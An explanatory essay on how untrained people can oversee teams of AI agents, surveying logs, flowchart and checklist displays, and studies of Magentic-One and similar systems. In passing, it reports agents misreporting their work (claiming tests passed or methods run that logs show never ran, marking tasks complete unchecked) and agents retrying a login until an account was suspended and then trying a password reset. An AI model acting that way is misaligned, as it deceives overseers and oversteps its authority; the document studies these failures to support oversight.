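# How people without technical training can oversee AI agents that work in teams

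## Multi-agent workflows and the people asked to oversee them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as a web browser, files or other software. If someone wants to know which of four suppliers is cheapest, a chatbot can offer an answer, while an agent can open the suppliers' websites, copy the prices into a spreadsheet and write the covering memo. In a multi-agent workflow, several agents divide up a task like this and pass their results to one another. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, plans the task, assigns parts of it to the others, called subagents, and assembles the results.

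The person who answers for the outcome of a multi-agent workflow is very often an untrained overseer: someone responsible for the agents' work who has no training in programming or AI, though they may know a great deal about the subject of the task. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users delegate discretion as well as labour, since the agent decides which procedure to follow and may change it halfway. Anyone who wants to know whether the result is sound therefore has to rely on the agents' records to find out what the procedure was.

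### How agents divide a task, and what they leave on record

Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft Research, makes a convenient case because its makers published the design in detail. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator with four subagents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. (ComputerTerminal contains no AI model and simply executes what it receives, but the paper counts it as an agent all the same.)

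The orchestrator starts by filling in a "task ledger" with the facts it has, the facts to look up or work out, and its educated guesses. From this it writes a plan in ordinary language, with each step assigned to a subagent. Neither the orchestrator nor the subagents have to follow the plan exactly, so a person who reads it learns only what the orchestrator intended at the time.

Before each step, the orchestrator then answers five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. If the team stalls too often, the orchestrator revises the plan and all the agents clear their working memory. The orchestrator also decides when the task is complete. Once it does, or when time runs out, it reviews the transcript and gives the user a final answer or its best guess.

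A run of this kind produces four sorts of record.

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The orchestrator, which may rewrite it during the task | The intended steps and who should do them |
| Log | The software that runs the agents, automatically | The actions and messages, in order |
| Trace | The interface, usually by selecting from the log; agents write part of the text | What the user can see of plans, actions and reasoning |
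| Report | The agent that addresses the user, normally the orchestrator | What the agent did, in its own account, and what resulted |

The log is the most neutral record available, but it needs to be read with some care because, although software writes it, much of its content is text that agents composed. For instance, after WebSurfer clicks on something, it returns a screenshot and a written description of the page. An overseer can use the log to confirm that WebSurfer sent the description, but must check the screenshot or the page itself to know whether the description is right.

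Almost no untrained overseer will read the log. Overseers instead get a simplified view, meaning any diagram, summary, checklist or report that stands in for the log. A view is faithful if it agrees with the log and includes everything the overseer needs to judge correctly. A report is unfaithful if it overclaims, meaning it describes work as done when the agent's log shows it was not. For example, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) mentions agents that describe a method their logs show they never ran.

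### Ninety messages about presidents' birthplaces

One of Fourney and colleagues' sample tasks comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 465 questions with short, checkable answers. The agents must name the two cities that are farthest apart from west to east among the US cities where presidents were born. They have to find every president's birthplace, look up the coordinates, compare them and put the two names in alphabetical order. The correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu.

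The 2024 paper uses the question only as an illustration. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, examined a run in which the five agents of Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages over this question. The raw log was 7,230 words long, and the answer was wrong. A second question, about a baseball player's statistics, took 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the agents got that wrong too.

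Epperson and colleagues chose these two questions because the team consistently failed on them, so we can't tell from them how often such teams fail. *MASIF* (2026) reports a broader sample, in which 113 of 165 Magentic-One runs on GAIA failed. Those runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models should fail less often. But their logs are probably no shorter, since agents now work on tasks for hours, while Magentic-One took minutes.

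The user would have seen an answer delivered like any other. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning and leaves the result looking plausible. The six people who looked for it in the study had advantages that an ordinary user would lack. All worked at Microsoft and had backgrounds in computer science, most had built agents themselves, and the researchers told them the correct answer beforehand. They still spent an average of about ten of their fifteen minutes reading before they tried a fix. At 240 words a minute, the log on the presidents would take half an hour to read once.

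Their diagnosis of the baseball run shows how blame spreads in a team. WebSurfer misread the table of statistics, but the orchestrator had given it a vague instruction that left out the necessary step of sorting the table. The agents also tended to fall back on a famous player from the same season. It would be hard to say which of these problems was the main error.

### Understanding, auditing and intervening

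"Oversight" covers at least three jobs here. Understanding the work means knowing what the agents did and why. Auditing it means judging whether the result is right and whether the agents did what the task required. Intervening means stopping the agents, redirecting them or undoing what they have done. Passi and Singh instead divide oversight by time, into steering before the work starts, monitoring while it runs and auditing afterwards. They add that intervention depends on knowledge and observation, because a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

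Yet a person can know what went wrong and still be unable to fix it, as the second part of the study by Epperson and colleagues shows. Eight new participants, all experienced with language models, received a failed run and a summary of its errors. Each then had half an hour with a tool that could rewind the team and rewrite its messages. Two of the eight got the agents to the exact right answer. Some of the others gave WebSurfer sensible instructions, such as to visit three sites before replying, but failed because WebSurfer can carry out only one action per instruction. If people with this background have this kind of trouble, an office manager will too.

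Overseers can also audit successfully without understanding the process. Someone who remembers that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu doesn't need to open the log to reject an answthat omits the city. Untrained overseers' subject knowledge is most useful in these cases, but it doesn't help when the result depends on something they don't already know.

Intervention is also limited because some actions cannot be undone. Epperson and colleagues point out that their rewind function cannot unsend an email. During the development of Magentic-One, Fourney and colleagues watched agents keep trying to log in to a test website until the site suspended the account. The agents then tried to reset the account's password. Someone who read the report afterwards could have understood what happened, but not in time to prevent it.

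### Who the overseers are

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) observe in *XAGEN* that designers and analysts now configure and maintain multi-agent workflows alongside professional developers, and that product managers and experts in other fields need to find faults in them. Most dashboards for inspecting agents are still designed for developers, with charts of running time, error rates and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). One of the twelve practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed relied on search-marketing strategists to evaluate results by hand. These strategists can tell a good result from a bad one but have little use for such charts. Only two of the twelve were themselves subject experts with limited knowledge of AI, and research on this group tends to rely on what their more technical colleagues report.

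Passi and Singh explain that when a biologist has an agent clean a data set, the agent may also be deciding which measurements count as errors, which is a scientific judgement.

In 2026 the large AI companies began to sell this arrangement to office workers in general. Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January. In *Claude Cowork*, written for project teams, Wolpers (2026) welcomed it because agents had until then required coding skills that most of his readers lack. On its product page, Anthropic suggests that a user evaluating four vendors have subagents research each one's pricing, support reputation and integration options, and then ask for a comparison. A purchasing manager who types that request is overseeing a multi-agent workflow and may well not realize it.

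OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes it as a single agent that can work on a project for hours and return finished documents. The person who receives the documents may not be able to tell whether one agent or a team produced them. Businesses can also buy agents for customer service and internal processes, such as Presence, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 22 July. Amazon's Bedrock service lets a supervisor agent coordinate specialised ones.

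In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who had taken up multi-agent tools early. The developers described "teams" of agents with roles such as assistant or reviewer, much as in a human workplace. They also complained of errors that spread from agent to agent and of agents caught in unproductive loops. It is unknown whether untrained users also think of agents as teams, but product language encourages them to. The comparison implies that an agent will query a doubtful figure it receives, as a colleague in a decent human team would, and that expectation needs checking.

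### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard catalogue of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which is derived from recorded runs of seven agent frameworks. MAST sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification of the result. "Information withholding", a type of misalignment between agents, means that an agent does not pass on information another agent needs. In one example, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor what the login required as a username, and the login failed. "No or incomplete verification", from the third group, means that the team does not properly check its output, so errors go undetected.

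*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63% were of types missing from MAST. However, the paper also says that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which is what matters here.

More recent models still lose information when they hand work to one another. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied over 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Price ceilings and approval requirements disappeared or changed when one agent delegated work to another. In an antitrust task, the lead agent listed an expert report as "not provided" when another agent, which it had never contacted, had the document. A lawyer reading that line could not have told that it was wrong. These agents acted for separate people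 or organisations and could not see one another's files. That setting is harder than a single office's workflow, so the failure rates may not apply there.

Shekkizhar and colleagues report that no agent in any of their runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Teams that work for a single user have a similar problem. When Fourney and colleagues had a language model sort the faults in Magentic-One's logs, the second most common was that agents marked tasks as complete without thorough checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. An unchecked error can therefore pass down the whole chain, and by the time it reaches the report it may look like something several agents agree on.

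Some evidence suggests that recovering from an error matters more than avoiding the error in the first place. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful debates among agents. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, while failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. The agents ran on fairly small open models and debated a shared question instead of dividing a task, so these results are suggestive at best for products like Cowork.

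Even specialists find it hard to assign responsibility. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds marked the step where each run had gone wrong, and all three agreed in 74% of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, because experts differ on what the correct strategy would have been. One practitioner described the problem to Wang and colleagues as "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?" and added that nobody yet knows. An overseer needs at least a rough answer to direct corrections to the right agent.

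There are four main views on what to do for untrained overseers. The first is that people can oversee agents if the interface shows them the steps in a form they can follow and interrupt. The second is that the display should be organised around the requirements of the task, with the agents' assumptions and the evidence for each result. The third is that the reading should go to an AI checker, a model that reads other agents' work or logs and judges, summarises or flags them. The fourth, held by Passi and Singh among others, is that oversight should not rest on untrained users at all, because failures arise in the gap between goal, plan and execution, where builders and employers have more power to prevent them than users do. Products mix these approaches. Anthropic's *The Claude Cowork product guide*, for example, promises both a layout of the steps and citations to the source files.

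## The case for showing people the steps

Many failures in agents' work would be obvious to anyone who could see the steps the agents took. Suppose a purchasing manager asks for a comparison of four vendors and receives a tidy memo that recommends one of them. If she can see that four subagents each researched a vendor, but only three passed anything to the agent that wrote the comparison, she knows not to trust the memo. She doesn't need to understand programming or language models to reach that conclusion, just as she wouldn't if four junior colleagues had done the research and one had never handed in any notes.

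An overseer who knows which agent did what, in what order and with which data can judge the work using common sense and whatever they know about its subject. The agents' final report alone gives them much less to go on, especially if the work contains an error that triggered no warning.

Asking an agent what it did only partly helps, because people need to know what to ask about, and after a long run they often don't know which decisions mattered. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with an imagined researcher who asks an agent why a prompting technique works on some reasoning tests and not on others, and who comes back the next morning. Overnight the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. The researcher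 could easily object to either choice, but only if she knew the agent had made it.

Suh and colleagues draw an agent's run as a tree of the directions it pursued, put off or ruled out, with links to the files each one produced. They had 14 researchers review one long run with this tree and another with an ordinary chat workspace. Both versions included the full transcript. The researchers reported that the tree made the agent's decisions clearer and the review less work, but these reports don't show whether it helped them catch bad decisions.

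### Boxes and arrows

Most displays of this kind borrow their notation from no-code automation tools such as n8n and Zapier, which let people connect their applications without programming. A box, or node, stands for one operation, such as fetching news articles. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another usually means that the second uses what the first produced. The path splits at a branch. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a workflow in which an AI model classifies articles from a news feed, and the relevant ones go to the messaging service Slack while the rest go to a spreadsheet. A loop is an arrow that leads back to an earlier node, so the workflow can, for example, handle customer reviews one at a time until none are left.

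Arrows can also mean only "and then", which is a weaker claim. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that two neighbouring steps in a log may have nothing to do with each other, while a later step may use a file from many steps before. If the arrows show only the order of events, the purchasing manager sees all four vendors in a row before the comparison. To see that one vendor's prices never reached the comparison, she needs arrows that show where the data went.

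Wu and colleagues analysed 10,803 such diagrams, all workflow templates that n8n's users had published by July 2026. The median template has 17 nodes, but its longest path has only eight steps. About 17% of the templates run in a straight line, 49% have exactly one point where paths split or join, and 24% contain a loop. Most people could follow a diagram of that size. However, people designed these procedures in advance and chose to share them. The agents that looked for presidents' birthplaces exchanged 90 messages, and a diagram with a box for each would be much harder to follow.

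The survey also suggests what a diagram leaves out. More than half of the templates (54%) contain a "Code" node, and an untrained overseer who opens one finds a program. Wu and colleagues used an AI model to sort the nodes, and by its count about half of the templates (51%) contain a step that an AI model performs, such as classifying or summarising. A box labelled "classify relevance" shows that a classification took place, but the overseer has to read the articles to know whether it was right.

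A diagram may also show something other than the run. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026), a framework for building agent systems, keeps three graphs separate. The first shows the system's agents and tools, the second shows the rules for what happens next, and the third shows the states a particular run went through, including any alternatives it explored. Zhang's example of the rules is a web agent that keeps acting until it has a result and then finishes. The diagram of these rules is a box with a loop, and it looks the same whether the agent succeeded at once or after thirty attempts. An auditor needs the graph of the run, which is easy to confuse with the graph of the rules because both consist of boxes and arrows.

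Drawing steps as a diagram is a much older practice than using AI agents. Business analysts have long drawn office procedures as flowcharts, and visual programming let people build software by connecting blocks. In a related tradition, programming by demonstration, users performed a task and the computer turned their actions into a reusable program. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) continue this tradition with a tool that turns a demonstration in the browser into a diagram. They argue that each box should stand for a recognisable task, such as reading reviews of a phone, because people without technical expertise find it hard to interpret or change low-level actions.

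*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) split a task into steps, gave each step to a separate call of the same language model, and displayed the chain as a flowchart that users could edit. The 20 people who tried it were designers, linguists, data analysts and engineers at a large software company, but none specialised in machine learning and half had never written a prompt. They rated the chains as more transparent and easier to control than a plain text box. However, nine found them more complex, and four had trouble seeing how a change to one step would affect the final result. *PromptChainer* (2022) later applied visual programming to such chains.

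These participants are more like untrained overseers than most people studied in this research, so their ratings support showing the steps. But each chain had three steps, which the researchers had designed in advance. An agent chooses its own steps, often a great many, and someone has to turn its log into a diagram.

### XAgen: comments and scores on a flowchart

XAgen, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, shows people the steps taken by teams of agents made with CrewAI, a popular framework. It reads the configuration files that define the team and draws a flowchart of the agents, tasks and tools. While the team works, a program searches the raw log text for known patterns and lights up each box when a matching event arrives. Users can replay a run, and they can click on a box to see its instructions, tool calls and the agent's stated reasons.

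No AI model draws this flowchart, so there is little risk of an invented step. But its layout comes from the configuration, which describes how someone set up the team, and the log determines which parts light up. If an agent does something the configuration doesn't cover, the flowchart may have no good place to show it.

A user who finds a weak result can attach a comment to the box that produced it. An expert might write that a table of earlier research lists authors and years but no findings. XAgen stores the comment with that box and passes it to an AI judge, which takes it into account on later runs. Users can also rewrite an agent's instructions in the same panel and run the team again.

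After each task, the judge, a language model, evaluates the output. It receives the task description, the expected output, any comments from experts and the agent's final answer, and replies "yes", "no" or "unsure" with a short reason. XAgen scores these verdicts as 1, 0 and 0.5, and a ring around the box shows the average over past runs. Three "unsure" verdicts fill the ring halfway, but so do one "yes", one "unsure" and one "no". The ring can also stay nearly full when the latest run has failed, so a user has to open the panel and read the verdict to find out how that run went.

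The judge doesn't receive the log, so if an agent says it compared twenty papers when it opened only three, the judge has no record to check that claim against.

Wang and colleagues based the design on interviews with 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation, seven of them developers. All 12 complained that current tools are hard to learn, and one estimated that a newcomer would need a week to install them and get started. Another could find errors by checking four terminal windows but had no idea how to do that with 50 agents. Participants asked for a clean picture of which agent was asking and which was answering, with inputs and outputs that open at a click. The paper doesn't label its quotations by role, so readers can't easily tell how much of this the two subject experts in the group wanted.

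Eight people from the same organisation, with widely varying experience of developing AI systems, then tried the tool. Each worked with one team of agents that designed a web page and another that wrote a survey of research. The researchers had set up both teams badly on purpose, so that the web page, for example, came out without its styling. Participants had 20 minutes per session to improve the instructions, using XAgen for one team and raw logs plus a commercial dashboard for the other.

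Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. Their favourite feature was the flowchart, although a flowchart scored low in a Microsoft study discussed later. They used the comments least, partly because they had so little time. Several said the judge helped them quickly find the agent at fault, and some copied its reasons directly into their new instructions.

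Wang and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found or how long they took, but plan to do so in future work. The study therefore shows only that eight people liked the tool better than raw logs and a dashboard made for developers, which is a low bar. The ratings also can't show whether the copying helped. It saved participants time if the judge was right, but may have built the judge's mistake into the next run if it was wrong.

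### From log to diagram in Trace2Flow

XAgen can rely on configuration files because its users define the team beforehand. Someone who types a request into a product such as Cowork has no such files, so the diagram has to come from the log of what the agent did. Trace2Flow, a research tool built by Wu and colleagues, does this for a single agent. They first surveyed 42 people who used AI agents at least weekly. The respondents reported trouble understanding what an agent had done, checking its results and finding where errors had occurred.

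Suppose a user asks an agent to screen the CVs in a folder and write its assessments to a spreadsheet. The agent lists the files, picks out the CVs, reads them, judges each candidate and fills in the spreadsheet. Trace2Flow converts the log of this run in three stages.

**Grounding.** The software matches each relevant tool call in the log to a type of node. The agent's listing of the folder becomes a `list_workspace` node. For each node, the software records which inputs and outputs it should have and keeps a sample of the output the agent actually received. This produces a catalogue of operations supported by evidence in the log, and the next stage may use only these.

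In the generation step, an AI model receives the user's request, the log and the catalogue, and writes a compact description of the workflow. It selects the operations, configures them and specifies how data passes between them. For example, it might name the listing step `list_1` and set the next step's input to `list_1.files`, which means "the files that `list_1` produced".

A compiler, which is ordinary software, turns this description into a diagram. Each operation becomes a box, and `list_1.files` becomes an arrow from the operation that lists the folder's files to the one that selects the CVs. The compiler checks that every operation referred to exists and that each output is of a kind the next operation can accept. If a check fails, the compiler returns the error to the AI model, which gets one more attempt.

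The compiler would catch a reference to `list_2.files` if there were no `list_2`, but not a valid arrow that misrepresents what the agent did. For example, the agent might never use the list of files and instead take the names of two CVs from the user's message, overlooking a third. The AI model may still draw an arrow from the list to the selection, because such tasks normally go that way. The diagram would pass because both boxes exist and a list of files is an acceptable input. The AI model can also leave out a step, which a check of references cannot detect.

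The boxes are based on evidence from the log, but the arrows and the choice of boxes are partly an AI model's interpretation. Overseers can partly compensate for this because Trace2Flow lets them open each box, inspect its inputs and outputs, and run the step again. In the main study, 20 regular users of AI agents judged runs correctly more often with the diagram than without it. But Wu and colleagues refined and checked the conversion from log to diagram on the same tasks they used in that study, so we don't know how well it would work on other tasks or on a team of agents.

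AgentTrails makes the interpretation visible. It draws a firm arrow only when a later step explicitly refers to something from an earlier one, such as a filename or a web address. When two steps merely share a value or a search term, it records a possible link. An AI model may then propose changes, and the software rejects any that break the order of events or refer to steps that don't exist. An overseer can tell all three kinds of link apart, and so could trust the firm arrows and spend their time on the doubtful ones. AgentTrails is still a prototype for developers and has not had a user study. Its makers have marked the 234 true links in ten logs by hand but have not yet published a full comparison.

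### From overview to detail

Even an accurate diagram becomes useless if it has too many boxes. The usual remedy is to show a few large boxes that users can open for more detail. *FLOWFORGE* (Hao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI practitioners who are designing a team of agents. They see the plan first, then zoom in to see the agents and each agent's settings. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) presents a design that applies the same idea for people who supervise a team of agents while it works.

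Zhou separates goals from tasks. A goal is a state of affairs that the user wants, such as a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. Tasks are what the agents do to reach it, such as searching for flights and paying. A user planning a trip first sees only the main goals: flight, hotel and itinerary. They can open each one to see the goals beneath it and correct them before the agents start. How work is assigned to subagents stays hidden unless the user asks to see it.

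While the agents work, the display shows progress towards each goal, and software checks the results against the user's constraints. In Zhou's example, the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. OrchVis flags both goals and opens a panel with two layers. The upper layer shows the goals and the lower layer shows the steps and tool calls behind them, so the user can see which subagents' results conflict. Suggested repairs appear in text beside the panel. The orchestrator pauses only the work that the conflict affects.

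For each goal, the software reports whether the agents have achieved it and also computes a score:

S = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints)

Hard constraints must hold, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. A worse flight can get a higher score. With λ at 0.5, a flight that breaks one of four hard constraints but satisfies every preference scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a flight that meets all four hard constraints and none of the preferences scores 1. The traveller might not even be able to afford the higher-scoring flight, so users should look first at whether the goal was achieved.

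Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users. The design assumes that people care about outcomes and look into the process only when a result seems wrong. That assumption is probably right, and the design spares users a lot of reading. But when an error isn't apparent in the result, users have no reason to open the lower layers unless the software raises a flag, and the software can check only the constraints it has. If the traveller forgot to mention that she needs step-free access, the software will mark the hotel goal as achieved even if the hotel doesn't have it.

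### Why the length of logs doesn't settle the matter

Critics of this approach can point out that the steps have always been available in the log, and that people can't cope with them. The six specialists who read Magentic-One's logs struggled. At least three of the 12 researchers and engineers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed typically need two hours or more to make sense of a run, even though they use agents daily or almost daily.

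But this objection applies to long chronological text, and people do better when the same steps have some structure. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, also using logs from Magentic-One. The top layer of its three-layer tool is a table of the orchestrator's plans, with each action marked as completed, failed or not started. Below it is a list of the operations within each action, and at the bottom is the log itself. Twelve developers of multi-agent systems each diagnosed two failed runs, one with these layers and one with the plain log, in 20 minutes per run. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 without.

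The layers helped most with unworkable plans and skipped actions, which a reader can detect only by comparing what the agents intended with what they did. Readers of the plain log have to scroll back and forth between distant passages to make that comparison. Participants who used the layers also agreed with one another more. With the layers, 58% of the failures were reported by all three people who examined the same run, compared with 20% with the plain log.

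The researchers had no list of the true failures to compare these answers with, so some of the additional findings may have been false alarms. The agreement may also have come from the shared summary. An AI model writes much of the upper layers, including an assessment of whether the agents were making progress, and three people who read the same summary will tend to notice the same things, whether or not it is right.

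*Graph of Trace* (2026) reports a similar preference for structure. Its system draws a graph of a scientific agent's work during the run, with an average delay of 1.6 seconds. Experts judged 98% of the nodes correct and rated the ease of interpreting the agent's work at 4.43 out of 5. With only the dialogue, logs and program code, they rated usability at 2.51. The two ratings measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The baseline also included source code, which an untrained overseer would not try to read.

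## The case for showing requirements, assumptions and evidence

A purchasing manager who asks for a comparison of four vendors may not know how the agents divide up the research, but she knows the comparison must cover all four vendors, use current prices and include the cost of support. The second approach builds the display around these requirements. For each one, the display shows whether the agents met it and where the evidence is. It also lists assumptions the agents made without asking her, such as pricing every vendor for 50 users.

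A checklist of requirements comes from the request, so it can reveal work that the agents never did. If the request asked for support costs and the agents forgot them, a diagram of their steps would not show the omission, but the checklist would have an unticked line for support costs. The checklist also stays about as long as the request, even if the agents worked all night.

The list of assumptions exists because people rarely specify everything in advance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a browser, runs code and handles files while the user looks on. Several participants changed their goals once they saw results, for example by ordering dishes they hadn't known were on the menu. They liked being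 asked questions, but being asked about every small choice would be exhausting. The researchers therefore wanted to show people those choices afterwards.

### Aquarium tickets in three displays

One of the tasks was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets for four visits. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two. The sum itself is simple:

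saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the five-year-old + ticket for the two-year-old) − annual passes

Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times. Only three of the participants noticed. Overestimating the five-year-old's price by $5 raises the saving by $20, and the final figure doesn't look odd.

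The agent also made choices that were open to dispute. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. On the aquarium's website, where Washington State residents have to tick a box to get their price, the agent assumed that the family lived outside the state. Only two participants realised this. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. Its assumption apparently depended on the website's layout.

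Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display, which they call Specification, to bring such things to the surface. In its final version, each requirement has a green tick if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if this is unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicts it. A list of assumptions follows. Icons beside each entry open the relevant screenshot, passage of text or piece of code, with the important part highlighted. For an aquarium run with the errors described above, the display might contain these entries:

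| Entry | Mark | What the link opens |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: daily price for an adult | Met | Screenshot of the ticket page |
| Requirement: daily price for a five-year-old | Unknown | The log entry where the agent finds no youth price and estimates one |
| Requirement: price of annual passes for the family | Met | Screenshot of the membership page |
| Requirement: comparison based on four visits | Met | The calculation |
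| Assumption: the family lives outside Washington | None | Screenshot with the residency box empty |
| Assumption: all four visits cost the same | None | Screenshot of the price for one date |

If the family had asked for official prices and the agent took them from another website, that requirement would get a red cross. An earlier version had only ticked and unticked boxes, so an empty box could mean either that the agent found nothing or that it got something wrong. The difference matters because a parent can quickly look up a missing price, but a contradicted requirement casts doubt on the answer itself.

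The researchers also designed a flowchart. For the aquarium, it might run from "open ticket page" through "find daily prices" and "find pass prices" to "calculate saving", with screenshots behind some of the boxes. The estimate would be hidden inside "find daily prices", which would look like any other box, and the sensible order of the steps can wrongly reassure people.

The third design, Citation, is a short paragraph that gives the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of the process. Users can click underlined names and actions to see a screenshot. In the aquarium example, the paragraph might explain that four visits cost more than the passes, with "ticket page" and "membership page" underlined. It is easy to read and lets a parent check the adult price immediately. But a paragraph has no obvious place for a price the agent failed to find, and it may present the steps out of order,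 which confused some participants.

A second group of 12 employees, most of whom had taken part in the first study, compared the three designs. On average they preferred Specification, and one person ranked it first because it was the only design that showed what the system could not find. Two people ranked it last, and one of them found it too confusing and mainly checked the full trace instead. In a later experiment, the final version raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

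In these studies, the researchers wrote the entries by hand. A product would need an AI model to write them, and a wrong tick could be worse than no tick. The list of assumptions can also be incomplete, and a short list may mean either that the agent assumed little or that whoever wrote the list missed something. Two participants in the later experiment worried about this. Others wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, which the test version didn't allow. With that feature, the parent in the aquarium example could correct "lives outside Washington" and get a new figure.

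Some people already keep such lists. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a simulation study done with the coding agent Claude Code, includes a register of every assumption and stand-in, with its source and a way to test it. The researcher also traced each reported number to a data file and the settings that produced it. The column on how to test each assumption would be useful in office displays, because an overseer who reads that "all four visits cost the same" may not know how to check.

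### Tying each claim to the action behind it

An agent's report contains claims that go beyond the user's requirements, and several systems from 2026 connect each claim to the logged actions that support it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's main example, the agent cleans a file of hourly air-quality readings and reports when each pollutant peaks. The file marks missing readings in a particular way, and an agent that mishandled them would get the averages wrong.

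LEDGER first records the session. Small programs save what happens when the user sends a message, before and after the agent uses a tool, and when the agent stops. Ordinary software copies the transcript unchanged and sorts it into records, each with a link to the original line. If the software can't recognize a line, it notes the gap instead of silently dropping the line.

An AI model then groups these records into units that a person can inspect. A command and its output form one unit, and each file, table or plot is a separate unit. The model groups related units into phases with labels such as "inspect", "execute", "validate" and "claim".

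The same model draws labelled links between the units. "Uses" and "produces" connect actions to files, "checked_by" connects a result to the step that tested it, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim.

Suppose the report puts one pollutant's peak at 7 p.m. A reviewer who doubts this can follow the links from that claim back to the plot and the table of hourly averages, then to the script that made them. In the example, the path also shows that the script crashed on its first run and that the agent repaired it, ran it again and looked at the output. A table of missing readings appears next to the results. An air-quality officer with no programming experience couldn't judge the script, but could see from that table whether a pollutant had too few readings for its peak to be reliable.

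As with Trace2Flow, the records are reliable, but the structure above them is an AI model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so reviewers can open the original records and see how the model built the graph. They demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions with a single agent and report no user study. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that this kind of structure helps. It reports that AI auditors identified corrupted claims more accurately from a structured research trace than from the report alone.

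A link to an action doesn't always prove a claim. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied reports that coding agents wrote for developers. Of the claims they extracted from the reports, 32% were about outcomes. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only commands that searched the test files and none that ran the tests. A display could easily link the claim to one of those searches and make it look well supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a display should link a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and flag the claim if there is no such action.

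*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping each claim as a separate record with its own verdict. In its example, a draft paper claims that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The system extracts the sentence, links it to the relevant row of the experiment log and compares the two numbers. If the log shows a smaller gain, the verdict is "unsupported", and the record keeps both values. Other possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "needs human review". A reviewer could then ask for every unsupported claim in the final draft and skip the thousands of unrelated log entries. This is still a proposal, and it works best for claims that software can compare with a number.

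*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) comes closer to what an untrained overseer could use. It presents a tool that shows the live web pages an agent relied on for its answer, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one task, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The page shows that the agent searched in Highland Park instead, and the user can correct the city without setting the other filters again. If the agent answered from memory, the tool has no page to show, which also helps the user judge the answer.

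Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people at a university, using recorded runs of a web agent. Half came from computing or engineering and the rest from fields such as law and business. Eight had never used an agent mode. When participants reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with a chat window that listed the agent's sources. They also reported less effort with HANSEL. But an AI model chooses which pages HANSEL shows, and it found only 86% of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, so a user could miss an error because the page that reveals it is missing.

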